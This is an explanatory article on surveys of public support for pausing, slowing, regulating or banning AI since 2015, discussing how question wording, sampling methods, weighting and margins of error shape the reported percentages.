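# Public support for pausing or slowing AI: what surveys have found since 2015

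## What have pollsters asked about slowing AI, and how do such polls work?

Since 2015, pollsters have asked people in the United States and other countries how they feel about the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and whether it should be held back. The early surveys mostly covered general hopes and fears. In 2023, pollsters also began asking about specific measures, such as a temporary pause or a ban. Campaigners and politicians quote the results, which are easy to misread because a percentage depends on how the question was worded and how the pollster found respondents, as well as on what people think.

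### The kinds of question

Poll questions about AI range from mild to severe. The mildest ask whether AI needs careful management, and people can agree without supporting any particular policy. Others ask about regulation, often through a new government agency, though regulation may or may not slow development. Some ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Pollsters also ask about slowdowns, pauses and bans. In a slowdown, development continues at a lower speed, because of rules or by choice. A pause temporarily halts development of some AI systems, for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition such as proof of safety. A ban prohibits developing a kind of AI, with no end date unless its proposers state one.

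The table has one example of each. All six come from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, kept up to date until January 2024.

| Kind of question | What respondents judged | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful management | Whether AI "requires careful management" | GovAI, published February 2023; 4,000 people in the US and Europe | 91% agree, 3% disagree |
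| Regulation | A federal agency for AI, on the model of the US drug regulator | Monmouth University, January 2023; 805 people in the US | 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Pace | Whether to accelerate AI development, slow it or keep about the same pace | Public First, March 2023; 2,052 people in the US | 33% slow, 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |
| Slowdown | Whether to slow development and deployment or speed them up | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023; 1,001 US voters | 72% slow down, 12% speed up |
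| Pause | A "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | The same AI Policy Institute poll | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| Ban | "Banning new research into AI" | The same Public First poll | 24% good idea, 48% bad idea |

The results ranged from 55% in January 2023 to 91% in February, 24% in March and 72% in July largely because the polls asked different questions, not because opinion moved that much. In the Public First poll, the same people answering the same questionnaire gave 50% support to a new regulator, 33% to slowing down and 24% to a ban on research. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, found an even wider spread among its 1,001 voters, with 82% wanting to go "slowly and deliberately" and 49% wanting the legally enforced pause. These answers are consistent, since a person can want care and still think a halt goes too far.

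The questions also differ in ways other than severity. Public First offered a middle answer, and more people chose it than any other. The AI Policy Institute used a forced choice between slowing down and speeding up (respondents pick between stated policies instead of supporting or opposing one). The questions vary in scope too. A ban on all new AI research would stop nearly everything, but a ban on a more powerful future kind of AI would leave today's products untouched, so a ban can be milder than a pause. A single trend line for "support for slowing AI" would combine answers to all these different questions.

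### The events behind the questions

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters could ask about a product that respondents might know. By the end of January 2023, 60% of respondents to a Monmouth poll had heard of it or something similar.

Two months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Fortune (2023) counted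 more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause only on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", not on AI development in general. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that research and products already on the market could continue, and suggests that a threshold of computing power could determine which systems the pause covered. A survey question can include very little of this detail. The first question about a pause in AI Impacts' list is from 3 April 2023, when YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Respondents who supported that had not necessarily endorsed a government moratorium or any particular line between permitted and forbidden systems.

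The third event came on 22 October 2025, when the same institute released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will develop it safely and controllably. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Almost 65,000 people signed that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the count has since passed 134,000.

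The second condition gives opinion polls an unusual role, since they are the obvious way to measure public buy-in. The institute published its own poll with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release as the institute later republished it, reports that 64% of Americans would hold superintelligence back until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to cover everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it would include people who were unsure or who merely wanted some rules.

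In 2026 some AI companies also called for slowing AI. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as the first leading lab to do so. By September, executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Respondents in that autumn's polls may therefore have heard the case for slowing down from the industry itself.

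### Finding the respondents

Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population (in the US, usually a list of home addresses), writes to them, and periodically surveys those who agree to join. For an opt-in panel, people sign up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays small rewards. Opt-in polling is cheaper, and many polls on pausing AI use it, including YouGov's.

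Opt-in samples are cheaper than probability-based panels but less accurate. In 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three samples from probability-based panels, each of about 5,000 US adults. It compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data on topics such as voting and health. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in samples were off by 11.2 points on average.

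How far this applies to opinions about AI is less certain, because no government record exists of what people really think about a pause. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who heads the Pew Research Center's work on methods, says the two types of poll may well agree when they simply measure what all adults think on a topic. Opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours. Kennedy also warns that fraudsters can now use AI to fill in opt-in surveys in bulk for the rewards. They have little opportunity to do this in a probability-based panel, because people can't enrol themselves.

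An older problem is human respondents who click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with traps, such as asking whether they had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% fell into at least one of four such traps. These people tend to say yes to everything, and 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. The general habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence, can inflate support for a pause because "support" is the yes answer to most questions about one. As a rough guide, if 7% of a sample always said yes and everyone else split evenly, the poll would show 53.5% support. That could turn a tie into a majority, but could not by itself produce the 70% figures that some polls report.

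### From answers to percentages

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those of under-represented groups for more and those of over-represented groups for less. The Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) explains that American college graduates, for example, take surveys more readily than other people. Graduates also tend to worry somewhat less about AI, the only demographic pattern that AI Impacts thought obvious across its surveys. A pollster who didn't weight by education would probably understate the public's concern. Pew typically weights by 12 characteristics, and its researchers consider age, race and gender alone insufficient.

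Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error puts a number on that luck. For a share p in a random sample of n people, at the customary 95% confidence level, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question. The 95% means that if the pollster drew many samples and added and subtracted the margin from each result, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges would contain the true share. The margin grows as the group shrinks. For a subgroup of 250 people, such as the youngest quarter of the sample, it is about 6 points.

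The published margin of sampling error is a minimum, because it leaves out error from people the pollster could not reach, people who refused, and people who misunderstood the question. According to Pew Research Center, the real error of a typical poll may be closer to double the published margin. For an opt-in sample, the formula does not strictly apply, because the sample is not random. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, reminded the annual conference of American pollsters that their professional association calls a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading".

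Polls on AI also differ in whom they are meant to describe. Some cover all adults. Fox News has surveyed registered voters, and the progressive group Data for Progress surveys likely voters, the people it expects to vote. Elected politicians have the most reason to care about likely voters, but these are also the hardest to sample, because about a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections and people are poor at predicting whether they will. Trussler points out in the textbook chapter *Election Polling* that wrong guesses about turnout add error that the usual margin of error does not capture.

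### Measuring change

Pollsters' results also differ consistently because of their methods, not because of differences in opinion. These differences are called house effects, and Pew's six-sample study suggests how they arise. It used the same questions, weeks of fieldwork and weighting throughout, yet the average errors of the three opt-in suppliers ranged from 5.0 to 6.4 points. A house effect does little harm within one pollster's own series. If a firm always overstates support for a pause by three points, the error cancels out in comparisons between its own polls, but not in a comparison of its January figure with another firm's June figure.

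For these reasons, pollsters can measure change only by asking comparable samples the same question. Monmouth provides one of the few long comparisons, because it repeated some of its 2015 questions in January 2023. The share worried about AI as a threat to human existence rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who expected AI to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Both polls have sampling error, so the margin of error for the difference between them is wider than for a single result, at about 4.4 points for two random samples of 1,000. The rise in worry is well outside that margin, while the one-point change on jobs and the economy is well within it.

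The date of a poll also matters. According to Pew Research Center, opinion on most issues is stable, but dramatic events can change it, especially while people are first learning about a topic, and some of those changes fade quickly. A poll taken the week after a famous open letter may measure a reaction that lasts only a few months.

### Collections of surveys

AI Impacts has compiled a list of 45 surveys about AI that it considers high-quality, often with the exact question wording, and flags sponsors that may have an agenda. The flags help because several of the groups that poll people about a pause support one. The list covers only the United States, ends in 2023, and carries a warning that part of the commentary is "quite out of date".

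The review by Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is broader. It covers academic studies as well as commercial polls, but it concentrates on the US and Britain and is not based on a systematic search of the literature. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States, though Germany had a monthly one from 2020 to 2024.

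The review also draws on AI SHARE, a Purdue University database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, all in English. So far, the database is mainly useful for showing researchers' methods, which are often weak. Of the studies with information on sampling, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments. Only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" option. Academic papers make up 92% of the public opinion surveys in the database, so it includes relatively few of the commercial and advocacy polls that ask most directly about a pause. Schiff, one of its creators, lists the database as still under development.

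A later article, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), urges governments and research institutions to fund standard questions and regular tracking, since small differences in terminology can produce very different answers. All three collections end before the superintelligence statement, so evidence of opinion since then has to come from individual pollsters who kept asking the same questions.

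## What did people say about restraining AI between 2015 and 2022?

Before ChatGPT, pollsters hardly ever asked about a pause. AI Impacts lists about ten surveys of Americans from 2015 to 2022, and its summaries include no such question. One likely reason is that no proposal for a pause was well known until the open letter of March 2023. Pollsters did ask about milder and harsher kinds of restraint, from "careful management" to a total ban. Most respondents wanted some sort of rules, and only a minority opposed AI itself.

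### Early fears

Monmouth University ran one of the first of these polls, interviewing 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. Monmouth asked what would happen to society if computer scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". In response, 42% expected more harm than good, 11% expected more good than harm, and 43% expected about equal amounts of each.

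Distrust of AI was already common in 1987, when Cambridge Reports, an American pollster, asked the same question. It found that 39% expected more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, and 29% equal amounts. Monmouth called the 2015 result slightly more pessimistic, but the rise from 39% to 42% in those expecting more harm could easily be sampling error or a difference in the pollsters' methods. The decline in optimism is clearer, as the share expecting more good roughly halved while the share expecting equal amounts rose 14 points.

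Monmouth named five tasks and asked whether giving them to intelligent machines was a good or a bad idea, which was the closest it came to asking about a law or policy. Most respondents (76%) called it a good idea for risky work such as coal mining. Majorities objected to self-driving delivery trucks (67%), robotic nurses that decide when to give medicine (65%), machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants (60%) and armed drones that decide which buildings to attack (54%). Oddly, more people objected to the trucks than to the drones, perhaps because respondents were thinking about which machines they might meet themselves.

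In May 2017, Pew Research Center (2017) found that 39% of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless vehicles and 53% were very or somewhat worried. We can't tell from either worry or a "bad idea" answer whether a respondent wanted the government to step in.

### Support for regulation

In an April 2017 poll of 2,200 people by Morning Consult, an American polling firm, 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation. Support for national regulation was nearly the same among Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%), and among people with and without a college degree.

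Many of these people knew little about what they wanted to regulate. When Morning Consult asked how much they had seen, read or heard about AI, 21% answered "nothing at all" and 27% "not much". Scherer, who writes about AI and the law, concluded in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (2017) that support was broad but not especially deep. Only 37% strongly supported national regulation, too few in Scherer's view to make it a campaign issue any time soon. Scherer also expected opinion to be volatile, because a major book, documentary or news story could quickly win over people who had no firm view.

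In the same poll, Morning Consult came fairly close to asking about a slowdown when it asked whether "we" should increase or decrease our reliance on AI. Respondents split evenly, with 39% on each side. Relying less on AI is not the same as developing it more slowly, but the even split suggests that many of the 71% who supported regulation wanted more AI. The poll also found that 51% supported continuing AI research and 32% were opposed.

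Half of the respondents in that poll also agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, while 31% disagreed. Nearly half had heard little or nothing about AI, so some of the agreement probably reflected people's tendency to agree with survey statements. A survey the following year, in which respondents rated AI alongside other dangers, produced very different results.

Support for regulation was still high in 2022, when MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Harris Poll found 82% of Americans in favour. That was 11 points higher than in 2017, but the questions were worded differently, so the difference does not show that support grew by that much. Respondents to MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* judged whether AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", which is a popular aim in its own right.

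### Careful management in Europe and the United States

The mildest question of the period drew the most agreement. In 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey, interviewed nearly 30,000 people face to face in 28 countries. It asked whether they agreed that "robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management", and 88% agreed while 7% disagreed. Fewer than half of the respondents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year.

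Europeans had agreed almost as readily before the question mentioned AI. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% in 2012 and 89% in 2014 thought robots needed careful management. High agreement on a question this mild is weak evidence of how much restraint people want.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked Americans the European question as part of the most detailed survey of these years. Between 6 and 14 June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 members of its online panel, chosen to match a random sample of American adults on key demographic characteristics. Despite the matching, this was an opt-in sample. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which kept them from presenting patterns they found afterwards as planned findings. They still called their results "more suggestive than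 conclusive".

They also ran the European question as a split-sample experiment. A third of the respondents said whether they agreed that AI requires careful management, a third answered the same question about robots, and a third answered it about both together. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the questionnaire as *Appendix B*, which shows 84% agreement for AI alone and 82% for robots alone. Chance could explain the difference. Across all three versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. The 91% that GovAI reported in February 2023 comes from a repeat of this question.

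The American figure was six points below the European one, but more Americans answered "I don't know", perhaps because they could see that option on a screen while most Europeans were talking to an interviewer. Among people who took a side, about 93% agreed in both places, so the gap doesn't show that Americans were less cautious.

People who agreed that AI should be carefully managed did not necessarily want the government to do it. They could have had in mind a regulator, a company's own engineers or nobody in particular. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) report in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. They also cite a 2018 poll in which half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems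 are designed and used.

### Support for developing AI

Zhang and Dafoe's main question was "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" Respondents first read a short definition and five examples of AI in use, which the survey software picked at random from a list of 14. The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 13% |
| Somewhat support | 28% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 28% |
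| Somewhat oppose | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 9% |
| I don't know | 10% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by 41% to 22%, but people who took neither side were nearly as numerous as supporters. The 14 examples may have raised support a little, because they included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, but no weapons. Offering a middle answer probably made both totals lower than Morning Consult's 51% for research and 32% against.

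People were less favorable toward a more powerful kind of AI. Zhang and Dafoe described "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today. This is weaker than superintelligence, but it is the closest these surveys came to the later questions about superintelligence. About 31% supported developing it and 27% were opposed. More people expected it to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%). The 34% includes the 12% who chose "extremely bad", possibly meaning human extinction. Some respondents must therefore have expected harm without opposing development.

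The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, yet AI ranked low among respondents' worries. Each respondent rated five dangers from a list of 15, and 28% of those asked about "harmful consequences of AI" gave it at least a 60% chance of happening within ten years. More than 60% said the same of large-scale cyber attacks. On average, respondents rated the harm from AI as both less likely and less severe than most of the other dangers. This comparison makes Morning Consult's 50% for "greatest existential threat" look inflated. People will agree that AI is a grave danger when a pollster suggests it, but in 2018 they did not place it near the top when they were also asked about other dangers.

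Support for development differed sharply between groups:

| Group | Support developing AI | Comparison group | Support developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income over $100,000 | 59% | Under $30,000 | 33% |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% | No such experience | 31% |
| Four-year college degree | 57% | High school or less | 29% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 35% |

These groups overlap (graduates tend to earn more, for example), so Zhang and Dafoe used a regression to separate the effects, and all four differences remained. Younger people, Democrats and people without a religion were also more favourable than older people, Republicans and Christians. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that self-interest may partly explain the differences, because women and people with little education or low incomes more often have jobs that machines could take over, but the survey can't test this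 directly. Europe had some of the same divides in 2017, when 67% of men and 54% of women viewed AI positively, and people who struggled to pay their bills were more often negative about robots and AI than people who almost never did.

People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the problems of governing AI as less important than other respondents did. This partly supports Scherer's guess from the year before that people who knew the technology better would be less keen on regulating it. The difference may also arise because people who like AI are more likely to study it.

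### The questions closest to a ban

The strictest measure that pollsters asked about in this period was a complete ban on AI. Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 20,107 adults in 27 countries for the World Economic Forum in spring 2019. Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019) reports that 19% agreed that AI should be banned altogether, while 48% disagreed and 33% did neither. Pollsters first asked about a pause four years later. The 19% may be somewhat inflated by respondents' tendency to agree with the statements they are given. In several of the countries, including Brazil, China and India, the online sample was also more urban, better educated or better off than the population.

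Support for a ban this broad is a poor guide to support for a narrower ban or a pause. More respondents wanted stricter regulation, with 48% favoring it for companies' use of AI and 40% for governments' use.

A SurveyMonkey poll for USA Today, apparently from around the start of 2018, found a much higher figure. In the newspaper's paraphrase, 73% of respondents preferred limits on the roll-out of newer AI technology "so that it doesn't become a threat to humans". If the question included that reason, rejecting the limits would have seemed like accepting the threat. It is also unclear who would set the limits or whether they would slow development. AI Impacts left the poll off its list of high-quality surveys. The result is consistent with a widespread wish for caution, but it is weak evidence that people wanted a slowdown.

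Other questions dealt with particular uses of AI. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of Europeans wanted robots banned from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. The 2021 AIMS survey, an American study of attitudes to the moral status of AI, included questions about bans on developing sentient AI. Facial recognition attracted more attention because it was already in use. Zhang and Dafoe note that several American states and cities had adopted or proposed moratoriums on its use by police. Such moratoriums pause the use of a technology but not its development.

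Ipsos' *Global Citizens OK with Government Use of AI and Facial Recognition* (2019) reports a survey of 19,105 adults in 26 countries about governments using AI and facial recognition to maintain order. Given three policies to choose from, 65% would allow this only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation, 19% would allow it as much as needed, even if that meant sacrificing privacy, and 16% would never allow it. Support for a complete ban ranged from 6% in Peru to 24% in Germany. People's tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain these answers, because respondents had to choose between policies. However, some may have chosen the middle option because it looked like a compromise. The question also combined AI with facial recognition, so the results don't show which of the two people objected to.

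There is less early polling on weapons. The clearest American example is Monmouth's question about armed drones, which 54% called a bad idea and 40% called a good one. Monmouth did not ask about a treaty or ban, and its question combined two possible objections, that a machine would choose the target and that it might confuse civilians with fighters.

The answers to these questions show that many people opposed giving AI certain jobs long before they had used a chatbot. The answers can't be added up into a measure of opposition to AI, because the people who rejected robotic nurses in Monmouth's poll were mostly the same people who welcomed robotic miners. People's reasons for wanting one restriction also may not justify another. Someone who would keep facial recognition from the police to protect privacy has no obvious reason to want a halt to training larger models, and someone who fears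 superintelligence may not mind cameras at an airport.

### Wanting both AI and rules for it

It may seem puzzling that AI and restrictions on AI were both popular, but people want many technologies and rules for them too. Most would like new medicines and would also like a regulator to test them first. The published percentages are enough to show that many respondents held both views about AI. If a share *a* of a population agrees with one statement and a share *b* agrees with another, then the share agreeing with both is at least:

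*a* + *b* − 100%

In the 2017 Eurobarometer, 88% of Europeans agreed that robots and AI need careful management, and 68% thought they were good for society, according to Innovators Magazine. So at least 56% agreed with both. The same calculation for the Morning Consult poll gives at least 22% who supported both national regulation and continued research. These are the lowest figures the percentages allow, so the true overlap was probably larger.

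A similar calculation applies to the American survey of 2018, in which 82% of respondents wanted AI to be carefully managed and 22% opposed developing it. At least 60% therefore wanted careful management without opposing development. Most of the people who wanted careful management were favourable, neutral or undecided about developing AI.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked more closely at how support and worry go together. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, report on 2,700 American adults whom YouGov surveyed online in February and March 2020. Some 53% supported research on AI and 17% were against it. At the same time 69% expected AI to have unintended consequences, and only 20% thought society was prepared for its effects. One might expect the supporters and the worriers to be different people, but the results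 by education suggest otherwise:

| View of AI | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the use of AI | 35% | 46% | 58% |
| Neither support nor oppose it | 40% | 32% | 26% |
| Oppose it | 26% | 22% | 17% |
| Expect unintended consequences | 57% | 71% | 82% |

The best-educated group was the most likely to support the use of AI and the most likely to expect unintended consequences. The pattern was the same for income. Among people in households earning over $100,000, 62% supported the use of AI, compared with 38% in households earning under $30,000. The shares expecting unintended consequences were 82% and 59%. People who followed science and technology news closely were also more likely to hold each view than people who did not.

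This is partly because educated people were readier to give an opinion. On unintended consequences, 33% of respondents with no more than a high school education chose the middle answer, compared with 14% of graduates. Respondents in general knew little about AI. Fewer than 15% felt mostly or very informed about any of the aspects the survey covered, and the average respondent got about four of nine factual questions right. But the graduates' answers are consistent with each other, because a person can expect modest unintended side effects and still think the technology worthwhile. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 28% of graduates were worried about a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less, so graduates probably expected milder problems.

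In Pew's 2021 survey of 10,260 Americans, 45% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them equally excited and concerned, while 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Nobody knows how the 45% would have answered a question about a pause. Support for a pause in 2018 was probably higher than the 22% who opposed developing AI that year, because a person can support developing a technology and still accept a six-month halt for safety.

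## Did ChatGPT change opinion, or only the questions?

Both changed, but the questions changed far more. AI Impacts had found about ten surveys of Americans on AI from 2015 to 2022. Its *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) already included about 28 from 2023 alone, several of which asked about slowing or pausing AI. These new questions make it easy to exaggerate the change in opinion. In 2018, 22% of Americans opposed developing AI, and in April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause, but these figures don't show that opposition tripled, because the two questions were about different things.

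A fairer test uses questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Few such questions exist, and some were asked years apart. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that ran weekly until April 2022 and daily from April 2024, so it has no data from the launch.

### Comparisons over several years

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 805 American adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and repeated most of its questions from 2015. The share worried about a threat to human existence rose from 44% to 55%. Those "very worried" rose from 16% to 25% and those "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%, while the two middle answers hardly changed. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 poll, including the effect of weighting. If the 2015 poll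 had the same margin, the margin for the difference would be about 8 points, so the 11-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce.

Most of Monmouth's other repeated questions got nearly the same answers in 2023 as in 2015. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. The share who called armed drones a bad idea rose more, from 54% to 63%, while self-driving delivery trucks became slightly more popular. Americans had apparently grown more afraid of machines that might kill people, but not more pessimistic about AI in general.

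The share of people who had heard "a lot" about recent AI developments also almost tripled, from 12% to 35%. Monmouth found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing, which suggests that the news didn't cause the fear. This isn't conclusive, because people who follow technology news tend to be better educated, and in 2015 graduates were much less worried than everyone else. The news may have raised their worry from a lower starting point.

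The second long comparison covers the statement that AI "requires careful management". *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports 91% agreement among 4,000 Americans whom YouGov surveyed for GovAI between 17 January and 8 February 2023, up from 83% in 2018. "Don't know" answers fell by six points over the same period, so much of the eight-point rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share who "totally agree" rose more, from 52% to 71%.

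Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the question invites people to agree. This affects the level of agreement more than the change between surveys, because the same wording should have encouraged agreement about equally both times. Their sample included 775 people from the 2018 survey. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether individuals had changed their minds, but that analysis was still to come when they released these first results.

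### Comparisons over a few months

MITRE and the Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 Americans on 3–7 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT came out, and repeated several of the questions with 2,063 people in July 2023. MITRE's *AI Trends* reports that the share who thought today's AI was safe and secure fell from 48% to 39%. The share who wanted industry to invest more in AI assurance, meaning checks that a system works as intended without unacceptable risks, rose from 70% to 81%. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that the share who thought AI was ready for critical uses in defence fell from 54% to 46%. For two random samples of this size, the margin of error for a difference is about 3 points, so all three changes are probably real.

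Support for regulation had much less room to grow, because 82% already wanted it in November 2022. In July 2023 it ranged from 78% among Gen Z to 90% among baby boomers, so the overall figure can't have changed much. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that support among local elected officials in the United States rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023.

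In the Harris polls, concern about AI was falling before ChatGPT. Between October 2021 and November 2022, it fell on all five possible problems that MITRE (2023) compares. Concern about a lack of transparency, for example, fell from 79% to 69%, and concern about AI running water, electricity and gas supplies fell from 77% to 63%. At least in this series, the loss of trust in 2023 was therefore a reversal rather than part of a steady decline.

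Pew has the longest series with closely spaced polls. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results for American adults:

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
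| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, concern was almost the same as a year earlier. That comparison is less exact than the others because the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Over the next seven and a half months, concern rose by 14 points with no change in the wording. The share of people who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the excited share fell by 5, which suggests that many of the newly concerned had been ambivalent before. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%.

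These percentages can be compared only with each other. In July 2023, within three weeks of Pew's survey, MITRE and Harris found that 46% of Americans were excited about AI's potential benefits and 54% were concerned about its potential risks. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no middle option. Comparing MITRE's 46% with Pew's 15% from the previous December would misleadingly suggest that ChatGPT had made Americans far more enthusiastic.

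### A ban on sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit think tank, asked Americans in both 2021 and 2023 whether they supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, meaning the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. In 2021, the first year of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, about 58% did. Published figures for 2023 include 62%, 69% and 70%, so the rise could be anywhere from 4 to 12 points.

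The figures seem to differ mainly because there were two AIMS surveys in 2023. The Sentience Institute repeated its 2021 questionnaire with 1,169 new respondents between April and June, then asked another 1,099 people a supplement of related questions in June and July. The 62% appears to come from the main survey and the higher figures from the supplement. The Sentience Institute's summary of the supplement gives both 69% and 70%, which could be two roundings of a result near 69.5%.

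If so, the like-for-like change since 2021 is the smallest one, from 58% to 62%. Chance could produce a difference of about 4 points in samples of this size, so support for the ban may hardly have grown. A year before ChatGPT existed, a majority of Americans already supported banning one kind of AI, though only 19% of people in the 27-country Ipsos survey of 2019 wanted to ban AI altogether.

### The first questions about slowing AI

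On 3 April, days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause. Support was 69% (41% strong and 28% moderate), while 13% were opposed and 18% didn't know.

With so many respondents, sampling error would be well under one point if the sample were random. The wording is a bigger problem. Before answering, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity,'" but they read no argument against it. YouGov was therefore measuring how people reacted to an expert warning on a subject that many of them had probably not considered. When YouGov asked another question that year about a six-month pause, 58% were in favour and 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed respondents arguments on both sides before asking about a pause on AI research,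 and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

The AIMS supplement was the first survey to test several ways of holding AI back on the same people. The Sentience Institute reports these levels of support:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| A six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
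| A ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | 63% |

The severity of the proposal mattered surprisingly little. A ban on smarter-than-human AI was only eight points less popular than a public campaign, which compels nobody to do anything. By contrast, only 24% in the Public First poll of March 2023 liked the idea of banning all new AI research, a far broader measure.

People's readiness to agree also raised these figures. When the survey asked whether people opposed regulation that slows AI, rather than whether they supported it, 37% said they opposed it. Support of 71% and opposition of 37% add up to 108%, so some answers must have depended on how the question was worded. Based on the reversed question, at most 63% could have been in favour, and that includes anyone who was neutral or undecided.

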